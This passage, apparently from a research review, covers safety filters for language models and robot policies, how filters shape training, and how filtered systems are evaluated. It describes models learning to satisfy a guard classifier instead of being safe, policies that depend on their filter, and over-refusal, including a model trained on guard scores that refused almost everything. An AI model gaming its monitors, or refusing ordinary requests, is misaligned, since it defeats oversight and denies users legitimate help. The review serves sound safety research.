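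These limits do not correspond to a known level of safety, because LARA's cost model, like HC-RLHF's, was trained only on comparisons between answers. Chittepu and colleagues set the limit at −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen to suit each model's starting cost.

They then compared LARA with two fine-tuned models, Safe RLHF and SafeDPO, on 1,024 test prompts, using the Llama model. When separate Beaver reward and cost models scored the answers, Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. Best-of-20 with LARA's λ of 0.6, which generates 20 answers for every one shown, was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. GPT-4o-mini, which rated each answer from 1 to 10, also put Safe RLHF first and rated best-of-20 about level with SafeDPO.

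GPT-4o-mini's ratings of best-of-20 barely changed when λ rose from 0 to 0.6 and then to 2. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge. Across all the methods, its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models, so both ratings may be measuring general quality. But the research group that built the Beaver judges also produced the data that trained LARA's cost model. The Beaver judges may miss the same problems as that model, in which case much of the apparent benefit of λ would be specific to the way they score responses. Human ratings could help decide between these explanations.

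Token steering did worse. All three token-level methods had better Beaver scores for harmlessness than the model with only supervised fine-tuning, but worse scores for helpfulness. The best of the three, controlled decoding, uses a network trained to predict the score of the finished answer. ARGS scores partial answers with a reward model trained only on complete answers.

### When more candidates make the system less safe

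Another way to select under a safety limit is to discard every answer that a guard classifier rejects and show the remaining one with the highest reward. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show that this can fail because the guard accepts a few unsafe answers. If the reward model scores those answers highly, a larger N makes it more likely that one of them is shown.

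Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each of 714 harmful prompts, and Llama Guard 3 filtered them. A separate classifier judged whether the selected answers were safe. With one candidate per prompt, 9.1% of the answers that passed the guard were unsafe. The rate rose to 13.4% when a Beaver reward model selected from 256 candidates, but fell to 6.8% when the Skywork reward model was used with the same candidates and guard.

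The increase came from prompts where an unsafe answer outscored an available safe one, which happened in 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. Prompts with no safe candidate left accounted for another 1.6 percentage points with either reward model. A guard's accuracy is therefore not enough to predict the safety of the whole system, because how much its mistakes matter depends on the reward model.

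Wachi and colleagues also tested a rule that spreads its choices more widely over the answers that pass the guard. This limits how much selection can magnify the guard's mistakes, however large N becomes, but it cannot remove them. With Skywork, 8.7% of the answers the rule chose were unsafe, a higher rate than when taking the highest-reward answer that passed.

LARA subtracts a cost instead of discarding answers, but it has a similar weakness when its cost model misses a harmful answer.

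### A budget for every answer

LARA limits only the average cost. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents InferenceGuard, which aims to keep the cost of each answer within a budget. It adapts Sauté RL, which adds the remaining budget to the state. Each answer starts with a budget of 10, and InferenceGuard subtracts the cost of every token, with a slight adjustment for discounting. If the budget runs out, the answer gets a large penalty instead of its normal score.

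The software generates the answer in blocks of 32 tokens:

1. It samples 128 possible continuations from the frozen model.
2. A critic, a network with about 0.7 billion parameters, reads the model's internal state and the remaining budget. It predicts whether the budget will last and how much reward the finished answer will earn.
3. The software keeps the best quarter of the continuations and extends them in the next block.
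4. If none looks safe, it samples again, without reusing the tokens that failed at the same positions. On its last attempt, it continues with the best it has.

Ji and colleagues prove that the ideal version is safe "almost surely", meaning with probability one. As in the theory behind Sauté RL, the penalty for exhausting the budget is infinite, so an optimal policy with a finite expected penalty must stay within the budget almost surely.

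The proof assumes that such a policy exists. It also requires costs that are never negative, so that the remaining budget cannot increase during an answer. Ji and colleagues report negative average costs in their experiments, so the cost model's raw scores do not meet that condition. The working system also uses a finite penalty, a learned critic and a limited number of candidates. The theorem does not cover what the system does when every attempt fails.

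They tested the system on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, with two underlying policies: Alpaca-7B and Beaver-7B-v3, the same model before and after Safe RLHF.

| System | Alpaca-7B: within budget | Alpaca-7B: reward | Beaver-7B-v3: within budget | Beaver-7B-v3: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 29.47% | 6.15 | 75.89% | 5.83 |
| Best-of-200, fixed λ | 54.2% | 5.25 | 85.8% | 6.61 |
| Best-of-200, budget for each answer | 60.07% | 7.51 | 97.76% | 9.01 |
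| InferenceGuard without critic | 88.14% | 7.08 | 99.7% | 10.26 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04% | 6.81 | 100% | 10.27 |

Alpaca's results show that limiting the average cost is different from limiting the cost of each answer. Best-of-200 with a fixed λ had a lower average cost than the version with a budget (−0.72 versus 0.67), but fewer of its answers stayed within budget. Ji and colleagues fixed λ at 5 and did not calibrate it as LARA does, so the table does not show how InferenceGuard would compare with LARA.

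The same cost model guided the search and measured its success, so a 100% success rate does not mean that every answer was harmless. The cost model may also be too strict. About 24% of Beaver-v3's unfiltered answers went over budget, far more than the share annotators labelled harmful in the Safe RLHF study, though the prompts and standards differed. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

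### The same filter on two policies

By this measure, the filter alone improved Alpaca more than training alone did. The filter raised the share of answers within budget from 29.47% to 91.04%, while training raised it to 75.89% and the two together raised it to 100%.

The best-of-200 results suggest why the filter could not fully make up for the weaker policy. With Alpaca, best-of-200 with a budget failed on about 40% of prompts, and raising N to 500 still left 34%. If Alpaca had a 29.47% chance of staying within budget on every prompt, 200 attempts would practically never all fail. Assuming that best-of-N picks an acceptable answer whenever it has one, Alpaca must almost never write one for the prompts where it failed. With Beaver-v3, best-of-200 failed on only about 2% of prompts.

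A filter that selects among a model's answers depends on the model giving acceptable answers a reasonable probability, a condition that *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* calls coverage. InferenceGuard can partly overcome poor coverage by dropping bad continuations early and forcing the model to try different tokens.

Safety training also reduced the filter's running time. InferenceGuard with its critic took 71 seconds per answer on Alpaca and 39 on Beaver-v3, while each model took little more than a second on its own. The filtered answers also had a higher reward with Beaver-v3 (10.27, compared with 6.81 with Alpaca), probably because the search had more acceptable continuations from which to choose helpful ones.

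## What does a policy learn when the filter is present during training?

A filter applied during training changes the experience used to compute each update, so it can change the underlying policy, whereas a filter applied only at inference does not change the weights. Most of the direct evidence comes from robot control, where several teams have trained policies with a filter and then tested them without it.

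### Filters and shields for robots

A robot safety filter checks each action that a policy proposes, such as the thrust of a drone's rotors, before the robot carries it out. If the action is unsafe, the filter substitutes a safe one, usually the one closest to the proposal. The filter has to predict where an action will lead, because a fast drone can be a metre from a wall and already unable to stop. A model predictive safety filter simulates the next short period and accepts an action only if a safe course remains afterwards. Filters based on control barrier functions slow the robot down as it nears the edge of a region known to be safe.

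A shield is similar to a safety filter. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a rule that lists the allowed actions in each state. The shielded policy keeps its chosen action if it is on the list and otherwise takes one that is. According to Oh and colleagues, engineers build shields for simplified models with finitely many states, while safety filters work directly on the robot's continuous states. According to *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), a shield can be discarded once training has produced an optimal policy, or kept as a monitor. Discarding it is safe only if the policy has learned to avoid the actions that the shield blocked.

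Adding a filter to a robot's policy after training can cause "chattering", in which the policy repeatedly outputs actions that would cross a limit and the filter blocks them. The robot then moves in jerks and wastes effort. The policy did not learn a better alternative because nothing corrected its actions during training. Engineers train with the filter in place partly to avoid this.

### A drone with and without its filter

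Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, taught policies to fly a simulated Crazyflie, a small four-rotor drone, along a figure-eight path. The reward measured only how closely the drone followed the path, with a maximum of 250 per flight. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the path, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would leave the permitted area.

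The team made three changes to ordinary training. A model predictive filter corrected every action, each practice flight began from a position where the filter could find a safe course, and the software subtracted

penalty weight × (distance between proposed and executed action)²

from the reward. The team trained five policies for each setting and tested them from 100 starting points, first with the filter and then without it.

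| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 82.8% |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 for breaking a limit | 210 | 222 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 0.23% |
| Filter, correction penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.22% |
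| Filter, correction penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 | 0.22% |

The policies that trained without a filter did better when the team tested them without one, since they could leave the permitted area to stay on the path. With a penalty weight of 1, the policy reached the best return in the table with its filter but could hardly follow the path without it, because it had learned to fly the drone with the filter correcting its commands.

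A weight of 10 removed this dependence on average, but the policy still flew much less consistently without the filter. The standard deviation of the return was 50 without it and 14 with it. The return also doesn't measure whether the policy stays within its limits. No version broke them with the filter on, but every version did once it was removed, although those with higher penalties did so less often. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise against removing the filter, even after training with penalties.

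The filtered system had a modest gain in return, with the best filtered policy beating the best unfiltered one by about 2%, and standard deviations of about 14 for each. Training with the filter helped more with safety during training and with learning speed. It also reduced chattering, measured by how abruptly the rotor commands changed, from 16.4 for ordinary training to 7.5 at a weight of 1. A large penalty for breaking limits, without any filter in training, reduced it further to 3.2.

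### A guarantee for the policy and filter together

Oh and colleagues show under what conditions training with a filter does not reduce performance. They call a filter perfect if it always returns a safe action and never changes an action that is already safe. An action is safe if the robot can still avoid failure forever after taking it, whatever chance events follow. They treat the filter as part of the robot's environment. In this "filtered" decision process, the policy proposes an action, the filter may replace it, and the reward and next state depend on the action the robot carries out.

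They prove that the best policy for the filtered process, run through the same filter, earns as much as the best safe policy, meaning one that never fails. A safe policy passes through the filter unchanged, so it earns the same in the filtered process as outside it. No policy can earn more there than the best safe policy, because the filter lets only safe actions through. Any reinforcement learning method that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges on the filtered one.

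Nobody can compute a perfect filter for a complex robot, so Oh and colleagues tested two approximations on a simulated car. The first simulated each proposed action, followed by a learned emergency manoeuvre, and accepted the action only if the car stopped safely. It allowed no violations during training in either of two tasks. The second used a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than two methods that trained without a filter. Both filtered systems earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered policies.

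The theorem gives no guarantee about the underlying policy, because when the filter replaces an unsafe proposal with a good action, the policy receives the good action's reward. Suppose a delivery robot can drive through a crowd for a reward of 10, take a side path for 6, or wait for 4. Only driving through the crowd is unsafe. Training includes a KL penalty with β = 1, so the ideal result is the tilted policy with the reward as its score. The table shows what the policy proposes.

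| Training | Side path | Wait | Through the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| No filter | 1% | 0% | 98% |
| Filter sends the robot down the side path | 35% | 12% | 53% |
| Filter makes the robot wait | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Filter sends it down the side path, penalty of 3 | 71% | 24% | 5% |

With any of the three filters, the robot never enters the crowd. But when the filter sends it down the side path, training raises the share of unsafe proposals from 30% to 53%. Proposing the side path and proposing to enter the crowd lead to the same action and the same reward, so training makes both more likely and keeps their original ratio of two to three. If the filter makes the robot wait instead, an unsafe proposal earns less reward than proposing the side path, so unsafe proposals become rarer. A penalty for each intervention has a similar effect.

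Even the most dangerous of the policies trained with a filter is less dangerous, when run without it, than the policy trained on reward with no filter. It is still more dangerous than the policy was before training.

### Why corrections teach so little

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) study the same problem for continuous actions. They use the term action aliasing for what happens when a filter that picks the nearest safe action maps many unsafe proposals to the same one. For example, if the highest safe thrust is 10, proposals of 11 and 40 both become 10 and earn the same reward. Every proposal between them earns that reward too, so a learning method that looks for small changes that raise the reward can't find any in that range.

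In one demonstration, researchers trained a critic to predict the reward of each proposal for a drone in a fixed position, then used it for 50 policy updates. Without a filter, the proposals moved to the best action, which was safe. With a filter, they stayed in the unsafe region, and the corrected actions still did not match the best action. A more accurate critic makes this worse because it reproduces the flat region of the reward more closely.

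The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, as in the drone study. With a squared penalty, a thrust of 11 incurs a penalty of 1 and a thrust of 40 a penalty of 900, so the penalty falls with every step back towards the safe range. A fixed penalty for each intervention would be the same at 11 and 40 and give no such guidance. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier studies in which proportional penalties often worked better. But any penalty also changes the goal of training, and in the drone study the highest penalty produced a policy with a lower return.

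Some engineers instead treat the filter as part of the policy and calculate how each weight affects the corrected action. Aliasing still occurs, because the calculated effect is zero when a slightly different proposal leads to the same corrected action. Markgraf and colleagues found that the basic version of this approach suffered more from aliasing than treating the filter as part of the environment, though the two performed about equally well with suitable penalties.

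### How often dependence forms

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran the largest test of dependence on a filter in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. "Run time assurance" is an aerospace term for a safety filter. They trained 880 policies to balance a pendulum or to dock one simulated spacecraft with another, in two or three dimensions, without approaching too fast. The ten policies in each setting differed only in their random starting points. The table shows results for PPO with a filter that hands control to a backup controller when the policy's action would lead to danger.

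| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that policies "sometimes" become dependent on the filter. Even within one setting, whether a policy became dependent varied with the random start. Penalties made dependence less likely but did not rule it out. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to later work, and the drone study suggests that it matters a great deal.

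Success rates can also fail to show that a policy depends on the filter. With another filter design in the 2D task, policies trained with the filter but no penalty docked successfully 85% of the time with the filter on and 83% with it off. But with it off, they broke the speed limits 155 times per run on average, in runs of about 230 steps. Policies trained with both the filter and a penalty broke them about once per run, as did policies trained without the filter but with a penalty for breaking the limits.

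That last method was consistently among the best in the study when the team tested policies without a filter. It is a simple form of the safe reinforcement learning described earlier, with a fixed penalty for violations. Its drawback is that the policy has to commit violations to learn from them, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be on a real spacecraft.

The study also tried recording the filter's action as if the policy had chosen it. This worked badly with PPO. On the pendulum, these policies scored 851 out of 1,000 with the filter and 307 without it, while the other PPO policies scored about 988 either way. PPO's updates depend on how likely the policy was to choose the recorded action, but here the filter had chosen it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues say that methods like PPO must record the action the policy proposed. Other methods can learn from actions the policy did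 not choose. For the critic in a filtered system, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends recording the executed action, so that the critic does not attribute outcomes to actions the robot never took.

### Training for the day the filter is gone

Some methods use the filter to teach the policy and aim to remove it afterward. In *Guided by Guardrails* (2025), a robot trained with only a filter moved straight through an obstacle once the filter was off. A robot trained with a reward for safety but no interventions behaved almost at random. A third version phased the filter out during training. The robot learned first to reach its goal and then to avoid obstacles, and by the end the filter rarely needed to intervene.

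*CBF-RL* (2025) combines a filter with a reward term that discourages actions the filter would correct. A humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter running. This is the best evidence that training with a filter doesn't always make a policy depend on it. Still, the paper describes the result as a reduction in unsafe actions, which is weaker than the guarantee a working filter provides.

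*Learn With Imagination* (2023) takes the most direct approach. While the filter keeps the robot safe, the software estimates which violations would have occurred without it. Training limits these "imaginary" violations, much as a constrained Markov decision process limits cost, so the policy learns from the estimated effects of the actions it proposed as well as from what happened.

### Learning to cooperate with the filter

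Other teams intend to keep the filter and want the policy to work well with it. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots for a game in which each tries to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Their method, S2C, first trains a filter against an opponent that tries to make the robot fail, then trains the playing policy with the filter in place, without penalizing the policy when the filter intervenes.

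In simulated tournaments, S2C won 76.5% of its games and avoided violations in 90.0%. Adding the same filter to four other policies only after training raised their safety by up to 22.4 percentage points but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. In a version with one attacker and one defender, this reduced the strongest of these policies' win rate from 68.1% to 46.0%. The policies kept proposing unsafe moves, and each correction interrupted their play.

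Wu and colleagues say that S2C's policy learns to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections. This fits the example of the delivery robot that has to wait, since a correction in a fast game usually delays the robot. But they also report that feints and sudden stops appeared earlier in training with S2C, which they attribute to the filter braking or steadying the robot near danger. So a policy could learn to avoid triggering the filter or to use it as a brake. The tournament results can't distinguish these possibilities, because none of the nine systems was S2C without its filter.

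An experiment on a simulated car in *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for avoidance. When the researchers removed only the part of their method that lets the policy learn from the filter's corrections, the average return fell from 19.2 to 9.0, and the share of safe runs fell from 100% to 98.4%. They suspect that the policy then proposed more unsafe actions, which also made it harder to train a good filter. With the full method, a simulated humanoid kept clear of protected areas in 99.95% of walks and retained 97% of the return it had without a filter. It also learned to fall away from the protected area when it was pushed too hard to stay upright. Its training reward had no term for keeping clear of people, so that behaviour came from the filter.

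### Four routes into a language model's weights

A filter can influence the weights of a language model in four ways:

- The model generates text with the filter on, and reinforcement learning scores the filtered result.
- Training subtracts a penalty whenever the filter intervenes.
- The model learns to imitate answers that passed the filter.
- The guard classifier's score becomes part of the reward.

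The first case has the same problem as the delivery robot. Suppose a filter replaces harmful answers with a standard refusal, and the reward model scores what the user sees. A model that writes harmful answers then gets the same reward as one that writes the refusal itself. Training would therefore not favor the refusal, and the harmful answers would return when someone ran the model without the filter.

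Penalising interventions would separate the two, but it is less reliable for text than for drones. The drone's filter used an accurate model of flight, so an action just inside the limit was safe. A guard classifier only estimates harm, and it makes most of its mistakes near its threshold. Ball and Haupt point out that training a model to have fewer answers blocked often pushes it towards answers that score near the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, an answer with a risk score of 0.49 passes and so does one with a score of 0.01, so a reward for passing does not train the model to lower the score any further.

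### Imitating what the filter lets through

Training a model to imitate filtered outputs moves the filter's effect into the weights. The best-studied case is best-of-N sampling. *Faster WIND* (2024) gives the compute this sampling requires at inference as the reason for moving the selection into the weights. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) train the model so that a single answer has the same distribution as the best of N.

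Sessa and colleagues' training objective combines two KL divergences, which penalize the model for rarely giving answers that best-of-N often picks and for often giving answers that best-of-N rarely picks. They repeat the process, using a slowly updated copy of the model as the new starting point. If every round matched best-of-4 exactly, three rounds would match the best of 64 answers from the original model, because each round multiplies the effective number of answers by four. They tested the method on summarization and on Google's Gemma models, using general reward models rather than a safety filter.

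Training a model to imitate answers that pass a safety filter would make the underlying policy safer, but the model would also copy the filter's mistakes. Suppose 30% of a model's answers to some prompt are unsafe, and the filter catches 90% of these and passes every safe answer. Of every 100 answers, 73 pass, and 3 of those are unsafe. A model that imitates the answers that pass will give unsafe answers to that prompt 4.1% of the time without the filter.

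| | Unsafe without filter | Unsafe with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30% | 4.1% |
| Model that imitates the filtered answers | 4.1% | 4.1% |

This is a large improvement for the underlying policy, but the filtered system gains nothing, because the remaining unsafe answers are the ones this guard misses. A developer who wants a second layer of protection after such training needs a guard that makes different mistakes.

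A developer can also keep the selection step and train the model to work with it. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes this from distillation because the training objective applies to the answer that best-of-N returns rather than to the model's single answers. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) develops the method. Each update requires N new answers, so the paper also uses a distilled model to approximate best-of-N with less compute.

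This is the closest parallel in language models to the filtered decision process, and it puts a similarly uneven pressure on the underlying policy. If each answer is acceptable with probability p and the selector never errs, the system succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If the selector chooses from N independent answers, each good with probability p, a small increase in p raises the chance of a good output by N · (1 − p)^(N−1) times that increase. With N = 8 and p = 0.5, the factor is 0.06, so the system gains almost nothing from a better underlying policy. With p = 0.05, it is 5.6. Training would therefore improve the model on prompts where it nearly always fails and largely neglect those where half its answers are bad, since the selector can already find a good answer to those in most cases.

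### Rewarding distance from the threshold

Ball and Haupt's method, Boundary Guidance, puts the guard's score into the reward. If u is the usefulness of an answer according to a reward model, and t is the guard's estimate of the probability that it is unsafe, the reward is

u + |t − 0.5|.

The second term is largest when the guard's confidence is highest, whether it classifies the answer as safe or unsafe. Four models were trained with GRPO on 7,880 prompts. About half the prompts were jailbreaks, and most of the rest were ordinary instructions. Llama Guard 2 was the guard in both training and testing.

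The table also covers the "prompt-aware" variant mentioned earlier, which rewards clearly unsafe answers to unsafe prompts and clearly safe answers to all other prompts. GPT-4.1 scored answers generated with the filter on. Lower harmfulness scores and higher helpfulness scores are better, and "before" means the same model and filter without the extra training.

| Model | Harmfulness: before | Boundary Guidance | Prompt-aware | Helpfulness: before | Boundary Guidance | Prompt-aware |
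|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 2.13 | 2.26 | 1.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 2.72 | 2.75 | 2.48 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 2.63 | 2.66 | 2.41 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 2.77 | 2.71 | 2.52 |

Boundary Guidance made every filtered system less harmful. Helpfulness changed little, with a statistically significant rise only for the smallest model and Gemma. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the table does not show how much the results would vary between runs.

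The prompt-aware version made three of the four systems more harmful even with the filter on, and it made all four less helpful. The models refused unsafe requests less often, and without the filter, users would have received every explicit answer the models wrote.

Because blocked answers count as harmless, the scores for ordinary Boundary Guidance do not show whether the underlying policy became safer. The reward is high for both clear refusals and harmful answers that the filter easily catches. In this case, GRPO generates eight answers to each prompt and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. If all eight are harmful, with risk scores between 0.6 and 0.95, the guard's term in the reward is highest for the most blatant one.

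In one case, the policy clearly learned to refuse. When Ball and Haupt dropped usefulness from the reward and kept only the guard's term, the smallest model began to refuse almost everything, and its helpfulness on ordinary requests fell from 3.14 to 1.24, on a scale where 1 means an answer of no value. The guard confidently rates refusals as safe, so they earn a high reward whatever the question. The larger models did not collapse this way with Llama Guard 2, but the 7B Qwen model's helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10 with ShieldGemma-2B, a much smaller guard.

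The method also depends on the guard's confident scores being correct. If the guard gives some kind of harmful answer a risk score of 0.01, that answer receives 0.49 from the second term, the same as a harmless answer with that score. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that training could make such answers more common. More generally, training on a filter's score can teach a model to satisfy the filter instead of being safe.

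They leave open what happens if the deployed system uses a different guard from the one in training. Operators replace guards, and a model trained to be easy for one guard to judge may be harder for the next one to judge.

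## How are filters evaluated, and what do they miss?

A filter that scores well with one set of prompts or one judge can do much worse with another, so a fair evaluation needs several measurements. Evaluators who want to learn about the underlying policy also have to run the model with the filter off.

### Unsafe answers and needless refusals

The basic measure is how often unsafe answers reach users, but researchers calculate this rate over different totals, such as all prompts or only the answers shown. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 3% of prompts, and a filter blocks 90% of all answers at random. Users then see unsafe answers to 0.3% of prompts, the same rate as with the far better filter in the opening section. But 3% of the answers shown are still unsafe, and the filter also blocks 90% of the safe answers.

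*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures that second kind of loss with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

The score depends on what counts as a refusal. With its original system prompt, Llama-2-70B-Chat refused 38% of the safe prompts outright. It partly refused another 21.6%, for example by calling a question harmful and then answering it, so its rate of needless refusals is either 38% or nearly 60%. Röttger and colleagues labelled the answers by hand, while most later studies use software. The detector in *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compares only the start of each answer with a list of standard refusals, so it counts a partial refusal as a full one.

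*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger test. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful prompts and then rewrote them as harmless ones. Three other models voted on which of the rewritten prompts were safe, and the test consists of the 80,000 that passed. The team estimates that about 1.8% of the prompts that pass such a vote are actually harmful. A hard subset contains about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models refused. Harmful prompts mislabelled as safe may be more common in this subset, because models are right to refuse them.

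Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Many of the jailbreak defences that Cui and colleagues tested also significantly increased needless refusals. A lower unsafe rate may therefore mean only that a system refuses more of everything. Evaluators can account for this by comparing filters at the same rate of needless refusals, or at least by reporting that rate alongside the unsafe rate. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports both kinds of refusal for a decoding-time method that cut refusals of harmless prompts by 10.35% on average and raised refusals of malicious ones by 0.13%.

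Fixed prompts also go out of date. By 2024, Llama-3-70B answered nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts properly, so the test could no longer distinguish between strong models. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduced a new set of 580 prompts and a second test based on longer conversations. The problem is worse for harmful prompts, because a human attacker can rephrase a blocked request and try again, which a fixed list of jailbreaks cannot do.

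A small test can also miss rare failures. If a system gives no unsafe answers to 520 prompts, its true failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

### Helpfulness, closeness and delay

Helpfulness scores can mislead when they include harmful prompts. Ball and Haupt used a scale from 1 to 4 on which an outright refusal scores 1, even when refusing is right. After their training, the largest model's system scored 0.33 lower for helpfulness on harmful prompts and 0.03 higher on ordinary ones. The drop on harmful prompts is probably what a developer wants, so helpfulness is easier to interpret when evaluators report it for harmless prompts alone.

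A filter can also change an answer's style or content without making it less helpful. To measure this, Einbinder and colleagues converted each filtered answer and the model's unfiltered answer into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculated how closely the lists matched. They reported the results separately for prompts where the unfiltered answer was safe, because a filtered answer should stay close to the unfiltered one only in those cases.

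KL divergence measures how close a filtered policy is to the original model at each token. In the four-token example from the section on building filters, the value filter kept half of the model's probability, which gives a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69, compared with 0.19 for the tilted policy. But if every token had passed the threshold, the value filter's divergence would have been zero, while the tilted policy would still have shifted some probability. The average divergence over many tokens therefore depends on how often the model comes close to producing unsafe text.

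Added delay and computation are simpler to measure, but averages don't show which users they affect most. A filter that rewrites flagged text adds most of its delay to a few answers, so evaluators should report the slowest cases along with the mean.

### Filters as their own judges

Suppose a model writes 100 unsafe answers in a batch of 1,000, and a guard classifier blocks 70 of them and no safe ones. The other 30 reach users. If the evaluators use the same guard as the judge, it will find no unsafe answers among those shown, because it has already blocked every answer it flags. A different guard that also misses 20 of those 30 would find the other ten.

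The models used for filtering and for evaluation often overlap. In Einbinder and colleagues' study, the same model labelled the filter's training data and judged the results. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested four automated safety judges, including LLaMA Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, which developers also use as filters.

### Judges that disagree

Independent judges also make errors. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers to jailbreak attempts and other harmful requests. StrongREJECT, an automated judge, had marked every answer as harmful, but the human labellers agreed in only 1,437 cases (22%). Four other judges did little better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers.

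These results describe hard cases because the sample left out every answer that StrongREJECT marked as safe, including most plain refusals, which are easy to judge. But errors on hard cases matter a great deal when a filter has made unsafe answers rare. Suppose a judge catches 80% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and a filter cuts the true unsafe rate from 10% to 1%.

| | True unsafe rate | Rate the judge reports |
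|---|---|---|
| Filter off | 10% | 12.5% |
| Filter on | 1% | 5.75% |

A tenfold improvement looks like a twofold one, because most of what the judge flags in the second row is harmless.

Using several judges is of limited help because they share many mistakes, which a majority vote would repeat. One of the four judges was right on only 17% of the answers that the other three all got wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends having people check a sample of the flagged answers and multiplying the reported rate by the share they confirm. This corrects for false alarms but not for harm that the judge missed.

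Some disagreement between judges is about the standard for safety rather than the facts. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala et al., 2026) compared six language models' judgments of the same answers. On advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. Most of the other judges rated nearly all of them safe.

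The study also shows why raw agreement can mislead. Two judges who each randomly call 90% of answers safe will agree 82% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The table gives the results for answers in English.

| What the judges assessed | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of regulated advice and automated decisions | 74% | −0.04 |
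| Safety of answers about violence, crime and similar topics | 92% | 0.60 |
| Refusals on violence, crime and similar topics | 95% | 0.90 |

Automated judges can therefore recognise a refusal far more reliably than they decide whether an answer is safe. The study had no human labels, so it measured the judges' consistency, not their accuracy.

Other comparisons also found that judges disagree. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) ran ten types of attack on 25 models and found large differences between the success rates measured with two common judges. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlation between judges and reports its own results using several of them.

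Changing the judge can reverse a conclusion. When Ball and Haupt trained the 7B Qwen model on the guard's score alone, the system's helpfulness rose by 0.03 according to GPT-4.1 but fell by 0.24 according to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Harmfulness fell according to both judges, so that result is more reliable.

### Testing with the filter on and off

None of these metrics shows whether a safety measure has changed the underlying policy. To find out, developers need to train one model with the safety measure and another without it, then test each with the filter on and off. The example below compares two safety measures by the share of unsafe answers.

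| Training | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 20% | 2% |
| Safety measure A | 3% | 1% |
| Safety measure B | 35% | 1% |

Users of the filtered systems would see no difference between A and B. With the filter off, A has made the policy much safer, while B has made it less safe than it would be with no safety measure. Under B, the policy has come to depend on its filter, as some of the drone policies in the previous section did.

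The training runs should start from the same weights and use the same amount of data and computation. They should also be repeated with several random seeds, because Hamilton and colleagues found that dependence can vary from one seed to the next.

Running each task twice, once with the filter on and once with it off, makes the comparison more precise and shows how often the filter causes a problem. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) did this with robot policies that turn camera images and instructions into movements. In one set of 500 paired runs, the filter made 122 unsafe runs safe and 7 safe runs unsafe, raising the share of safe runs from 40.4% to 63.4%. The filter predicted the effect of each action with an exact simulator, which a robot in a real kitchen would not have.

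### Counting what the filter corrects

When a filter judges complete answers, its record of blocked answers can reveal changes in the underlying policy. If the guard catches a share t of unsafe answers and wrongly blocks a share f of safe ones, the model's own unsafe rate is

(share blocked − f) / (t − f).

In the opening section's example, the filter blocked 4.64% of answers, with t at 90% and f at 2%. The formula gives 3%, which is the model's true rate.

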